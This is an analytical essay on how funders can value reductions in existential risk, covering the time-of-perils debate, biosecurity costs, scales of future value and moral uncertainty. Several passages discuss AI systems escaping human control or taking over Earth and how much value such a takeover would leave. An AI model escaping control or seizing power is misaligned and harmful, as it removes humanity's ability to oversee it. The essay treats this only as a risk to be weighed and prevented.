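During the dangerous century, the gain grows roughly in proportion to how long the protection lasts. Protection that lasts 100 years is worth about twenty times as much as protection that lasts five, although both halve the annual risk. Extending it by another 400 years adds less than a fifth to the total, because little risk remains to be halved. Two projects with the same f can therefore differ greatly in value, so funders should consider how long a project lowers risk as well as by how much. If the danger never passed, protection in later centuries would make up a larger share of the gain.

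### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad has a general reason to doubt the time of perils: people who think risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Risk has to fall two-hundredfold to get from 20% to 0.1%. He examines three reasons to expect such a fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord thinks humanity could grow more patient, prudent and united even if individual people don't. Thorstad thinks the argument lacks detail. He accepts that a united world would care more about prevention, since each country now counts mainly the harm to its own citizens. But if a country has a twentieth of the world's people, counting everyone's interests would make prevention at most twenty times as important to it. More patient institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, would also help,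 but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument, which Thorstad counts among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose from extinction, so the best policy moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, this shift is fast enough to drive risk towards zero, though risk may rise first. Thorstad objects that AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous as technology advances, rather than as people consume more. Safety research can also create danger, since a method for deflecting asteroids could direct one towards Earth. Finally, the model describes what societies ought to do, but real governments tend to underfund protection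 that benefits the whole world.

Space settlement might also make humanity harder to destroy. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from an AI system that had taken over Earth, or from a pathogen that travellers could carry. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but founding them could take millennia, and humanity would probably not survive that long at a 20% risk per century.

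Even if a low risk is achievable, every later generation must maintain it. Thorstad notes that if the target is one in a million per generation, a single generation that runs a 10% risk uses up the allowance of 100,000 generations. Ord agrees that people neglect this problem. He has suggested a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to stay within its share of a limited risk budget.

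### AI as the way out

Many people who believe in the time of perils expect advanced AI to end it. Thorstad mentions the argument in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* and sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that the paper left out the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another replied that one paper shouldn't try to rebut the whole case about existential risk at once.

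One version of the argument appears in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad. It distinguishes state risks, such as the risk of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons exist, from transition risks, which humanity faces once. Superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. If humanity survives its arrival, or if such AI is impossible, the danger may be over. A benign system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also suppress other risks. The critique gives a 5% to 10% chance that this or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author admitted, when asked, that the figure was a subjective judgement.

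Commenters on Harris's summary disagreed about whether AI would have this effect. One thought AI would be a recurring risk, because systems more capable than people could escape human control in any century. Another noted that AI might reduce risk without removing it. If it permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future would rise only from 4v to 9v. A third replied that a civilisation near the limits of technology would no longer face surprises and could build defences against every danger it knew of. A lasting risk of 10% per century would then require a threat with no affordable defence, and the commenter guessed there was a 20% chance that such a threat exists.

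Making AI safe is worth far more than never building it if safe AI is the only way to reach lasting security. Suppose later risk falls to 0.1% per century with safe AI but stays at 20% without it. A one-point cut in risk is then worth 10v if it comes from making AI safe, but only 0.05v if it comes from never building advanced AI. The case for AI safety work then depends on AI's potential benefits to humanity as well as its potential harms. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) thought these extra assumptions would make such work less attractive to many funders, and unattractive to anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence.

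### Uncertainty about later risk

Nobody knows what existential risk will be in later centuries, and averaging the possible rates understates the chance of long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses two estimates of the annual risk of extinction: 0.1%, from the Stern Review on climate change, and one at least ten times lower, from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. At 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. At 0.01%, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the case where the risk is low. Using the average of the two rates, 0.055%, gives only 0.4%.

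The same is true of the choice between the Simple Model and the time of perils. Suppose a funder gives a 10% credence to later risk of 0.1% per century and a 90% credence to later risk staying at its present level. If present risk is 20%, getting through this century is worth 0.9 × 5v + 0.1 × 1,000v = 104.5v. If it is 2%, getting through is worth 145v. An absolute reduction of a given size is therefore worth about 1.4 times as much at 2% risk as at 20%, while a given relative reduction is worth about seven times as much at 20% as at 2%. Even a modest credence in lasting safety makes the value of a given absolute reduction vary less with present risk than the value of a given relative reduction.

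This assumes that the credence in humanity becoming safe is the same at both levels of present risk. Someone who puts this century's risk at 20% because people handle technology badly should probably also doubt that humanity will become safe, which would bring back some of the penalty for pessimism.

Bentham's Bulldog relies on the same kind of uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that a humanity saved now would live to reach it, prevention becomes 100 times less valuable. That matters little if the future might contain 10⁵² people, since even a 0.01% credence in that figure gives an expected number of 10⁴⁸. One commenter objected that expected payoffs often fall as the promised reward grows. Ord defends estimates of this kind as expectations, but also thinks there is a decent case against comparing projects by expected value when so much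 of it comes from unlikely outcomes. A funder who shares that worry can accept the arithmetic without basing the budget on it alone.

### The cost of biosecurity

Later risk can change a practical recommendation. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1% in relative terms. They assumed that, without extinction, the population would be 10 billion for a million years, which gives 10¹⁶ years of life. They used three models to estimate how often such a catastrophe would occur, and concluded that the programme was worth its cost under all three.

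Thorstad recalculated the cost with a background risk of 20% per century. If b is the biological part of that risk and a century contains 10¹² years of life, a 1% relative cut in b in every century adds

10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

years of life. If the programme lowers the risk only this century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01b / r.

| | Biological catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | 20% background risk, cut in every century | 20% background risk, cut this century only |
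|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Model 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Model 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The $5 for Model 1 appears to be an error, since the inputs give $0.50. Thorstad compares the results with global health charities, which he says save a year of life for about $100. Under Model 1, a programme that lasts only this century costs 2.5 to 10 times as much per year of life saved. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so they could still justify the programme under Model 1, but hardly under Model 2.

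Ord thought it reasonable to assume that humanity would last as long as a typical species, and thought the assumption of permanently high risk was more contentious. A 1-in-400 chance of surviving as long as the nautilus would alone give an expected lifespan of more than a million years. Thorstad's results depend heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant at 20%. With a background risk of 1% and a cut to the risk in every century, his estimates for Models 2 and 3 return almost exactly to the original figures.

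The time of perils has a similar effect. If later risk falls to 0.1% per century, a cut in risk that lasts only this century costs 1/200 as much per life-year as in the last column of the table. Under Model 1, the cost is $1.25 to $5 per life-year, far cheaper than global health. But it is still about $180 to $500 under Model 3 and more than $300 under Model 2. If biological extinction is as unlikely as in Models 2 and 3, this programme would save fewer years of life per dollar than the best health charities, even if risk fell this low after this century.

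## Fraction of future value: the zero, the unit and the denominator

Two futures of equal length can differ enormously in how good they are, so a measure of future value needs a scale that covers whole futures. Counting the centuries or lives saved is not enough, because it assumes that each is worth about the same. The scores for Projects A, B and C are on such a scale, but what it means for a future to be worth 0.40 still needs to be defined.

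### Building the scale

The construction in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, starts from gambles:

1. Rank every prospect. A prospect is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. For any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Check that the ranking is consistent. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X must be better than Z, and some gamble between X and Z must be exactly as good as Y. Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not change which is better.
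3. Give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1.
4. To value any other future, compare it with a gamble that offers a probability p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the p at which the two are equally good.

A future is therefore worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. In the example, F is 0.40, so surviving this century is as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. A step from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a step from 0.9 to 1.

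Extinction here means that no people remain and nothing of moral value replaces them. Forethought puts the best feasible future, which need not be perfect, at the 99.99th percentile, so only about one in 10,000 equally likely futures would be at least as good.

The numbers show which prospects are better, but people may have other reasons for choosing between them. Someone could think a gamble with humanity's survival is better than a safe but mediocre future and still think it wrong to impose that gamble on everyone. The scale also doesn't fit moral views on which some futures are incomparable. On those views, step 1 fails, and there may be no p that makes the gamble exactly as good.

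### Why the zero and the unit need arguments

The ranking in steps 1 and 2 doesn't determine a unique set of values, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, leaves the ranking unchanged. Temperature scales work the same way. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 15°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68° and 50°.

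Project C gains 2.25 times as much as Project A whatever the zero and the unit, but moving the zero changes the percentage by which each project raises the expected value of the future. On the original scale, C raises that value from 0.342 to 0.35055, an increase of 2.5%. If a funder moves the zero to a future worth 0.2 on that scale, perhaps one in which humanity never leaves Earth, and keeps the best feasible future at 1, the expected value becomes 0.1775 and C raises it by 6%.

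In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of definitions, the philosopher Hilary Greaves deals with this by treating the value of humanity's future as a difference, namely the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A fraction of that value is then a ratio of two differences, which is the same on every scale. The funder still has to justify using extinction as the point of comparison. It is a natural choice because many projects aim to prevent it, but Greaves notes that people dispute how bad extinction would be. Some give little or no weight to the loss of people who would never exist, some put a very high priority on reducing suffering, and others think the harm humanity does to animals outweighs its value. Step 3 is impossible for anyone who thinks extinction would be at least as good as the best feasible future.

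The unit can also be unstable. Suppose that a future spread across many galaxies would be a million times as good as the best future on Earth. One forecaster gives it a 0.02% chance, and another gives it a 0.005% chance. The 99.99th percentile is then a galactic future for the first forecaster and the best future on Earth for the second. They agree on how good every outcome would be, but the best future on Earth scores 0.000001 for the first and 1 for the second. The second forecaster must also accept that the expected value of the future is at least 50, because a 0.005% chance of something worth a million adds 50. Forethought tries to limit such disagreements by using the probabilities that a much better informed observer would hold, but nobody knows what those are. A published score is much easier to interpret if it comes with a description of the future that counts as 1.

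### Two denominators

A claim that a project adds "1% of the value of the future" could mean 1% of the best feasible future, or 1% of the value that humanity can currently expect. In the example the expected value is 0.342, so dividing by 0.342 converts the first kind of share into the second:

| Project | Gain as a share of the best feasible future | Gain as a share of the currently expected future |
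|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38% | 1.11% |
| B | 0.36% | 1.05% |
| C | 0.855% | 2.5% |

In the last column, A and B score the same as they do on the proportional rise in survival, because neither project changes F, so F cancels. The share of the currently expected future extends that measure to projects like C.

If the best feasible future turns out to be twice as good as people thought, every score in the first column halves. A falls to 0.19%, B to 0.18% and C to about 0.43%, so their order stays the same. The last column doesn't change. This assumes C still makes the same concrete improvement. If its supporters still claim "one percentage point of the best feasible future" after the estimate doubles, they are claiming twice as large an improvement as before.

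News about risk has the opposite effect. If AI risk turns out to be 50% rather than 10%, the currently expected value falls to 0.19. A one-point cut in AI risk still adds 0.38% of the best feasible future, but it now adds 2% of the currently expected future. Both denominators give the same ranking when a single funder compares grants at one time. Funders who disagree about risk, or who want to compare grants made years apart, are better off using the best feasible future as the denominator, provided they agree on what it is.

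In the 2021 discussion of what to pay for a basis point, one participant proposed redefining the unit as 1/10,000 of the step from a catastrophic future to a near-optimal one. The participant argued that avoiding a catastrophe before 2121 isn't what people ultimately care about, and that the new unit would also cover projects that don't affect existential risk. If the catastrophic future has a value of 0 and the near-optimal one a value of 1, Project A is worth 38 of the new basis points, Project B 36 and Project C 85.5. Project A lowers total existential risk by 95 ordinary basis points.

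The difference between the two units depends on how good a surviving future would be. The participant who made the proposal thought that if humanity avoided catastrophe for a century, it would very probably be heading for an excellent future, so the units were almost the same. Another replied that many extremely good futures would still achieve less than 1% of what humanity could. If surviving futures are worth 0.01 on average, removing one basis point of existential risk adds a hundredth of a basis point of future value.

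With the new unit, a funder can also price C. A funder who pays $100 million per basis point of total risk and estimates F at 0.40 should pay $250 million per basis point of future value. At that rate, A is worth $9.5 billion and C about $21 billion.

### How existential catastrophe became a loss of expected value

The choice of denominator also affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of existential risk to cover premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested this wording on two cases. In one, a totalitarian regime takes over the world with no chance of escape, and a supervolcano kills everyone thousands of years later. Under a definition based on extinction, the eruption is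 the existential catastrophe, but the regime did most of the damage, as Bostrom's wording correctly implies.

In the other case, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event people want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, if the takeover happens and the chance of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes.

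This "large fraction" is a share of the currently expected value of the future. Suppose that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping and recovering its earlier prospects. The takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 0.342 to 0.00342, and losing all hope of escape then lowers it to zero. Each event destroys at least 99% of the value expected at the time. As fractions of the value of the best feasible future, however, the losses are 0.339 and 0.003. A funder who simply counted existential catastrophes would treat the two as equally worth preventing, although preventing the takeover does 99 times as much good.

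Cotton-Barratt and Ord also name the opposite kind of event, an existential eucatastrophe, after which the future has much more expected value than before. An escape from the regime would be an example, and the origin of life was probably another. Making such an event more likely can add a great deal of future value, even if doing so reduces no existing risk.

Greaves compares a wider set of definitions. She points out that extinction must be premature to count as a catastrophe, since physics makes it inevitable eventually. Extinction also need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings replace humans. Even with these qualifications, a definition based on extinction leaves out a permanent dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which advanced technology never returns.

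Another candidate definition counts as an existential catastrophe any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Suppose someone helps a stranger cross the road, and this slightly changes who is born later and so leads, a century on, to a permanent dictatorship. Under this definition, helping the stranger would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, because nobody could have predicted the outcome, so it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

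Expected value avoids that result but raises a problem about evidence. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it. If they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery itself does no damage. Her preferred definition therefore asks what the future would be like if an event happened, while holding fixed everything that the event doesn't cause. The takeover then counts as a catastrophe and the discovery doesn't. In simplified notation, an event qualifies if

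expected value before − expected value given the event > α × (expected value before − expected value given extinction).

The large fraction α is deliberately vague, and Greaves suggests 90% or 50% as reasonable values. In the example, with α at 50%, an event qualifies if it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.342 to below 0.171. If the threshold were instead a loss of half the value of the best feasible future, even extinction would not qualify, because it would destroy only 0.342.

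Definitions based on "potential" run into a similar difficulty. If potential means the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow destroys none of it. If potential means how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course, many dictatorships also destroy none of it, because the problem is that humanity won't follow that course. Greaves concludes that potential makes sense only as another name for expected value.

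Greaves's last case is a sadist who, in this century, creates and tortures more people than are expected to live after 2200. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, although it isn't permanent. Greaves accepts that a definition might exclude such cases to keep attention on more realistic dangers, but a funder who scores projects by expected value has no reason to exclude them.

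### If other life would replace humanity

Extinction has a value of exactly 0 only if nothing else of value takes humanity's place. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They think that if humans alone died out, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

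Both possibilities reduce the value of preventing some extinctions. If there is a 60% chance that another species on Earth would build a civilisation as good as ours, preventing a pandemic that kills only humans is worth 40% of what it would otherwise be.

For aliens, MacAskill and Trammell offer a formula. Let f be the expected value of a surviving future, and f* the value of the best feasible one, both before allowing for aliens. Let q be the share of humanity's potential resources that aliens would use if humanity didn't exist. The formula assumes that humanity and the aliens would split those contested resources evenly, that they would use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Then

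F = (f − fq/2) / (f* − fq/2).

The amount fq/2 is the value that aliens would have created with the resources humanity takes from them. Subtracting it from both f and f* lowers F, because f is smaller and so loses a larger proportion. With f = 0.40, f* = 1 and q = 0.5, F falls from 0.40 to 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33.

The formula appears to leave out the half of the contested resources that humanity gives up. If q is 1, aliens would use everything just as well without humanity, so humanity should make no difference on average, but its contribution under the formula is still half of f. When q is 0.5, counting both halves changes F only slightly, to about 0.31, and strengthens the conclusion that aliens lower F.

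Aliens also make it more important which catastrophe a project prevents. An AI system that took over Earth might spread through space and keep aliens out, which a pandemic wouldn't do. The table assumes that q is 0.5 and that such a system would claim as many resources as humanity:

| Outcome | Value created by humanity | Value created by aliens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.40 |
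| A pandemic ends all intelligent life from Earth | 0 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AI takes over, spreads and creates nothing of value | 0 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

Preventing the pandemic gains 0.20 and preventing the AI takeover gains 0.30. Projects A and B were almost equal when both catastrophes were worth 0, but a one-point cut in the risk of this kind of takeover is now worth about 1.5 times as much as the same cut in the risk of this kind of pandemic.

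If value is the difference that life from Earth makes, the takeover has a negative value, because it leaves the universe worse off than if intelligent life had never arisen here. MacAskill and Trammell therefore suggest shifting the scale so that such a takeover has a value of zero when comparing efforts to prevent it with other projects. Extinction by pandemic then has a positive value, but the differences in value between outcomes stay the same, and so does the ranking of projects.

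Estimates of q depend on an unresolved question in decision theory. The forum post *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess of 84% and a conservative figure of 64%. If q is 84%, preventing an extinction that left our cosmic resources to aliens would be worth only 16% of its usual value. Both figures assume that people should treat their own choices as evidence of what exact copies of them do elsewhere in the universe. This assumption gives extra weight to universes with many civilisations, because they also contain more copies. According to the post, the claim in its title is mostly incorrect if people should count only what they cause directly.

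The assumption that aliens would use resources as well as humanity would is no more certain. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that the future may be worse if another civilisation or an uncontrolled AI settles space than if humans do. If the aliens in the table created nothing of value, preventing the pandemic would gain 0.30 instead of 0.20.

### Scoring every moral view from 0 to 1

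A value of 0.40 also depends on a moral view, and many people are unsure which view is correct. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people who remain in our solar system, with no war and very little suffering. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, this future is worth almost nothing compared with a civilisation that fills 20 billion galaxies, and Forethought gives it an illustrative value of 0.0001. If there is instead an upper limit to how good a future can be, the same utopia might be worth 0.8. A funder who finds both views equally plausible could average the two values and get 0.40.

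This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on both views. The scale does not justify that assumption, because step 3 sets the gap to 1 for each view separately. If the gap were a thousand times larger on the unbounded view, the combined value of the common-sense utopia would be (1,000 × 0.0001 + 0.8) / 1,001, or about 0.0009.

Forethought's main objection to scoring each view from 0 to 1 is that a moral view would lose influence because the universe is large, which Forethought finds absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe humanity could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future far better, so any improvement of a known size became a tiny fraction of it. A funder who kept scoring each view from 0 to 1 would have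 given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about such improvements.

A moral theory lets us compare differences in value within that theory, but it provides no exchange rate with other theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of utilitarianism, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the worse off. Prioritarianism could be described as utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse off, or as utilitarianism with less concern for the better off. Both descriptions produce the same ranking of options, but they imply different exchange rates between the two theories.

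The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that, in each decision, people should treat the best available option as equally good on every moral theory and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that a decision may matter much more on one theory than on another. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), he added that the rule can reverse the ranking of two options when a third becomes available, and that it is arbitrary to equalise the best and worst options rather than, say, the best and the average. Scoring all futures from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future avoids the reversal, because these endpoints stay fixed from one decision to the next. The objections about stakes and arbitrariness still apply.

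Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend a different method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They rescale each theory's values so that all theories have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, and argue that this comes closest to giving every theory equal influence. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 79% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of the best feasible future. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is then about 0.10 on the unbounded view and 0.32 on the bounded one. Equalising the two makes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future about 3.2 times as large on the unbounded view as on the bounded one.

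A third approach uses judgments that two views share to link their scales. The unbounded view and a view with only an upper limit share judgments about how bad suffering is. The view with only an upper limit also shares judgments about good futures with the fully bounded view, which has both an upper and a lower limit, so it can connect the other two. In Forethought's illustration, this chain makes the gap 10,000 times as large on the unbounded view as on the fully bounded one.

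| Method | Size of the gap on the unbounded view, relative to the bounded view | Combined value of the common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Score each view from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Equalise the variance | 3.2 | 0.19 |
| Link views through shared judgments | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Forethought compares a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a near-best future. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future worse than extinction. With equal credence in all three views, 0-to-1 scoring strongly favours the cautious option, equalising the variance slightly favours it, and linking the views strongly favours the ambitious option.

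Forethought cautiously concludes that the unbounded view should carry more weight than 0-to-1 scoring gives it, at least when every option is better than extinction. The essay mentions the reply that supporters of the unbounded view would want most of their influence in possible universes where far more value is achievable than in ours, and so should have little influence here. No method of comparing value across theories is generally accepted. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that "in a certain sense, this work failed". Several philosophers think such comparisons are never possible.

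This uncertainty does not affect the choice between Projects A and B if the catastrophes they prevent are equally bad, because both work only by raising the chance of survival. It does affect how either compares with C. Suppose humanity can expect the common-sense utopia if it survives, and C would raise the value of a surviving future by 0.01 on either view. On the bounded view, A gains 0.0076 and C gains 0.00855, so a small difference in cost would decide between them. On the unbounded view, C gains 9,000 times as much as A.

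## Catastrophes short of extinction, and futures worse than it

Projects A and B both prevent catastrophes that leave nothing of value. Many real dangers would leave something, and some futures could be worse than nothing. The main cases are:

- a disaster, such as a nuclear war, that kills much of humanity but from which the survivors recover
- a collapse of civilisation after which people live on but never rebuild
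- a dictatorship that rules the world permanently
- a takeover by AI systems that leaves some value, perhaps because the systems have good lives or spare some people
- a future with so much suffering that extinction would have been better

A count of existential risks must classify each catastrophe as existential or not. Every catastrophe classified as existential counts as much as extinction, and preventing any other counts for nothing. Fraction of future value instead weights each outcome by the value it would destroy.

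### Counting catastrophes and weighing them

Suppose humanity faces four dangers this century, at most one of which can happen. The table gives each loss as a share of the value of a surviving future, so extinction is a loss of 100%.

| Outcome | Chance | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 100% | 2.0 points |
| AI takeover | 8% | 90% | 7.2 points |
| Permanent dictatorship | 5% | 70% | 3.5 points |
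| Nuclear war | 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| Total | 25% | | 12.9 points |

The 2% for nuclear war is the chance that humanity never recovers from one, which the example treats as a total loss. After the other 98% of wars, the long-term future is as good as before. The chance of some catastrophe is 25%, but the expected loss is therefore 12.9%.

Suppose a project halves the risk of dictatorship, from 5% to 2.5%. It scores 2.5 percentage points if a permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe and zero if it doesn't. Weighted by value, it scores 2.5 × 0.70 = 1.75 points. If a surviving future is worth 0.40, as before, that is 0.7% of the value of the best feasible future.

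Greaves defines an existential catastrophe by the share of currently expected value it would destroy. Here, the currently expected value is 87.1% of the value of a surviving future. A dictatorship would leave 30% of a surviving future's value, a loss of about 66% of what is currently expected, and an AI takeover would leave 10%, a loss of about 89%. Both count as existential catastrophes at her 50% threshold but not at her 90% one.

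| Project | Score with a 90% threshold | Score with a 50% threshold | Score by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk of extinction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the risk of AI takeover | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Halve the risk of dictatorship | 0 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Halve the risk of nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The count ranks these four projects correctly with the lower threshold, but it exaggerates the value of preventing a dictatorship. With the higher threshold, it ranks extinction first, although halving the risk of a takeover does 3.6 times as much good.

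Counts are a worse measure when a project lowers the risk of one catastrophe but raises the risk of another. Suppose a world government with sweeping powers of surveillance would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by 1 point. The gain is 1 point if we count only extinction and zero if we count both. If a dictatorship would lose 70% of the future's value, the gain by value is 0.3 points, and the project would do harm if it raised the risk of dictatorship by more than about 1.4 points. Counts also don't reflect efforts to make a catastrophe less bad. A constitution that reduced the loss under a dictatorship from 70% to 60% would gain half a point by value but nothing by count.

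However, a funder who weighs losses has to defend the weights. If a dictatorship would reduce the future's value by only 20%, halving the risk of one is worth 0.5 points instead of 1.75.

### The near-zero threshold

MacAskill and Trammell set the threshold for survival much closer to zero in Forethought's essay on the basic case for better futures. They count humanity as surviving the century unless, by 2100, something has essentially guaranteed a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100%. They chose "near zero" because, from many moral perspectives, a misaligned AI takeover is very unlikely to have a value of exactly zero. With a threshold of exactly zero, most current work on the long-term future would arguably not count as survival work.

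Even so, neither the takeover nor the dictatorship in the example counts as an existential catastrophe. If a surviving future is worth 40%, the takeover leaves 4% and the dictatorship 12%, both far above the 0.1% threshold. A takeover would have to destroy at least 99.75% of a surviving future's value to count. On this definition S is 97.8%, and F, which now includes takeovers and dictatorships in its average, is 35.6%. Their product is 0.348, the correct expected value. A funder who grouped takeovers and dictatorships with extinction but kept F at 40% would get 0.339, which omits the value that remains after a takeover or dictatorship.

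The choice of label doesn't change how much good a project does. But someone who used this threshold and aimed only to maximise S would ignore the largest danger in the example.

Whether a dictatorship qualifies depends heavily on its chance of ending. Suppose life under the regime is worth nothing, and escape would restore a future worth 40%. Any chance of escape above 0.25% then lifts the expected value over the threshold. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape therefore doesn't qualify, although it is an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

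The other question is how value grows with resources. On the unbounded view, Forethought's common-sense utopia is worth 0.01%, which falls in the near-zero band. A regime that kept humanity in the solar system forever would therefore count as an existential catastrophe however well it treated people, and so would a free society that chose to stay there. A harsh empire that settled billions of galaxies might not count as one if its subjects' lives were even slightly good. On the bounded view, where the same utopia is worth 80%, how people are treated matters far more than how much territory they settle.

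### How much value an AI takeover would leave

The 90% loss in the example is an assumption, and people who think about AI takeover disagree about the true figure. One view is that, leaving aliens aside, the loss would be total. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of AI systems that are not sentient and pursue a valueless goal such as making paperclips.

A second position is that some value would remain. AI systems might be sentient, and a civilisation of minds that enjoyed existing could be worth a great deal even without humans. The systems might also leave people alive but without political power, one of the milder outcomes that Cappelen and colleagues distinguish. If people kept Earth and the AI systems created nothing of value elsewhere, the loss would be almost total on the unbounded view of value but might be small on the bounded view.

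Others fear that a takeover would be worse than extinction, because the systems might create minds that suffer, either in simulations or as tools.

Some definitions leave out the welfare of AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines one of its outcomes as the permanent loss of sufficient human civilisational capacity, whether or not people survive. A takeover that replaced humanity with billions of happy AI minds would meet this definition. The definition may suit an analysis of how humans could lose control, but a funder weighing the outcome would still need a view on what those minds are worth.

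None of these positions rests on a measurement, since nobody can observe what an AI system would do with the world after taking it over. But ranking the projects in the example doesn't require a precise figure. Halving the risk of takeover is better than halving the risk of dictatorship as long as a takeover would lose more than about 44% of the future's value.

The figure matters more for efforts to make the future under misaligned AI somewhat better even if the AI kills everyone. MacAskill and Trammell mention such work and think almost nobody will fund it. If the chance of a takeover is 8%, cutting the loss from a takeover from 90% to 80% would gain 0.8 percentage points of the future's value, about as much as lowering the chance to 7.1% and leaving the loss at 90%.

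### Whether civilisation would recover

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He argued that the last two differ much more than the first two, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. The argument assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has described a stronger form of this view, in which humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its long-term prospects almost unchanged. Its own work on global catastrophes also covered less severe ones.

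Recovery, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, requires only that societies can keep or regain the capacities they need for a viable future, not that they restore today's institutions or technology. The paper also warns against confusing the chance of an irreversible collapse (0.2% in the example) with the chance that a collapse, once it has happened, proves irreversible (2%).

The forum essay *Irrecoverable collapse* gives several reasons to doubt that people would rebuild. Industrial civilisation has used up the most accessible fossil fuels, and its author doesn't know whether charcoal could replace them. The Scientific Revolution may have been a lucky event that wouldn't happen again. If a permanent collapse prevented 99.9% of future lives, it would be nearly as bad as extinction, and disasters that kill most people are probably much more likely than disasters that kill everyone. If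 they are fifty times as likely, a 2% chance of no recovery would make the two dangers about equally important.

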